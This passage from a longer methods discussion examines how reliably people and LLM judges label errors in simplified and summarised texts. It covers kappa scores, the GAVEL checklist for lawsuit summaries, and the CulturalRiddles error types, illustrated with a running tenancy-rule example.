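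Good agreement between people does not guarantee reliable machine labels. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), which classifies errors in models' step-by-step reasoning, two people reached a kappa of 0.906. But the researchers hand-checked only 300 of the 30,000 outputs, and an LLM judge labelled the rest. When they ran the judge twice on another 600 outputs, the two passes agreed on 90.3% of those without a failure, 7.7% of cases where the model kept calculating after finding the right answer, and none of the cases where an early error spread unnoticed through later steps. Misreading an exception and then drawing a wrong conclusion about a tenant is much the same kind of error as this last one.

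### Checklists instead of labels

An alternative to classifying errors is to check whether a text contains particular pieces of information. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) does this for summaries of American civil rights lawsuits. Legal experts had drawn up a list of 26 items that a summary should cover where they apply, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement.

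An LLM extracts the information for each item from the model's summary and from an expert's summary of the same case, then compares the two. For an item with one value, a match earns 1, a partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0. Items with several values, such as a list of court rulings, earn credit for each matching value. The program combines the results into precision, recall and F1.

The researchers tested 12 models on 100 cases, whose documents ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a precision of 66.6%, a recall of 55.3% and an F1 of 59.1%. Most models had higher precision than recall, so omissions were the larger problem. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates but between 0 and 0.12 on three items about settlements, so an editor would know to check the settlement terms. However, only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and these models are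 no longer the strongest available.

People applied the checklist fairly consistently. When three annotators extracted the items from the same ten summaries, their average agreement score was 83.6 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 72.2 against the human results, the highest of the five judges tested. Both scores are probably too high because, to save time, the annotators started from GPT-5's extractions and corrected them. Any entry they left unchanged automatically matched GPT-5's and that of anyone else who left it unchanged. When annotators only had to decide whether two values for an item were equal, overlapping or different, agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57.

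A checklist covers only what its designers thought of. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the list, on average 6.8 per summary, and added a separate score for them. A checklist for the tenancy rule would catch Output A, which lacks the written notice and the exception. Outputs B and C would pass because they restate the whole rule before making an error. An extra item such as "any example reaches the right result" would catch Output C, but the person applying it would have to work through the rule as carefully as an annotator using the label "incorrect example".

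Someone also has to write the list. Lawsuits share a structure, so one list can serve thousands of cases, but each article of a statute has its own conditions and so needs its own list. For medical reviews, Dou and colleagues had a biology student spend eight hours turning Cochrane's guidelines for plain-language summaries into 29 items. Most simplified texts also have no expert summary to compare with, so the items have to come from the source. When models extracted the legal items from case documents, the best score was 46.9, compared with 72.2 from a finished summary. A single article is far shorter than a court file, so listing its conditions should be easier.

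### Detail and consistency

Annotators usually agree more on a score than on the reason for it. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tests models on riddles from many cultures. Its human annotators agreed closely on whether an answer was right, but their kappa on 13 detailed error types was only 0.31, or 0.41 when choosing different types with the same score counted as partial agreement. The researchers mostly blame their guidelines, which were open to interpretation on questions such as when an answer deserved partial credit. LLM judges showed the same pattern, with a kappa of about 0.8 on accuracy and between 0.38 and 0.52 on error types.

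But the number of categories doesn't fully explain how much annotators agree. In the study by Vendeville and colleagues, agreement on whether a sentence had any error was lower (a kappa of 0.34) than agreement on fluency or alignment errors. Any disagreement about a lost detail also becomes a disagreement about whether the sentence is error-free. In the study of models' reasoning, the two annotators agreed almost perfectly on several detailed error types. Agreement seems to depend more on whether annotators can recognize an error from something visible in the text or have to judge how much a change matters.

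A practical compromise is to record detailed labels and merge the ones that annotators confuse before comparing models. For example, Le's labels for omission and oversimplification could be merged into "lost condition or detail" in a published table, while editors repairing a text could still see the original labels. The merges should be based on the confusions that annotators actually make, which is another reason to publish kappa for each type.

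Some disagreement between annotators may be legitimate. Vendeville and colleagues expect that their error definitions will eventually need to follow the needs of each audience, because the importance of a detail depends on the reader. An annotator who pictures a language learner and one who pictures a patient could label the same omission differently and both be right. Forcing them to agree would raise kappa but make the dataset less informative. Ramnath and colleagues also find that the importance of a detail depends on the reader. They found a missing turn in 29.7% of their summaries and some missing detail in 73.4%, and they leave any standard between these two to later work because it depends on who will use the summary.

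This argument explains only part of the disagreement. Whether a sentence contradicts its source does not depend on the reader, yet agreement on information errors was the lowest of all. The argument also does not easily explain why someone would label the same sentence differently the second time, unless they had pictured a different reader. Researchers could test it by having annotators label the same sentences twice, once with no reader specified and once for, say, a tenant who has complained by telephone and wants to move out. If agreement rose sharply in the second round, the missing reader was the problem; otherwise, the definitions or the training would need work.
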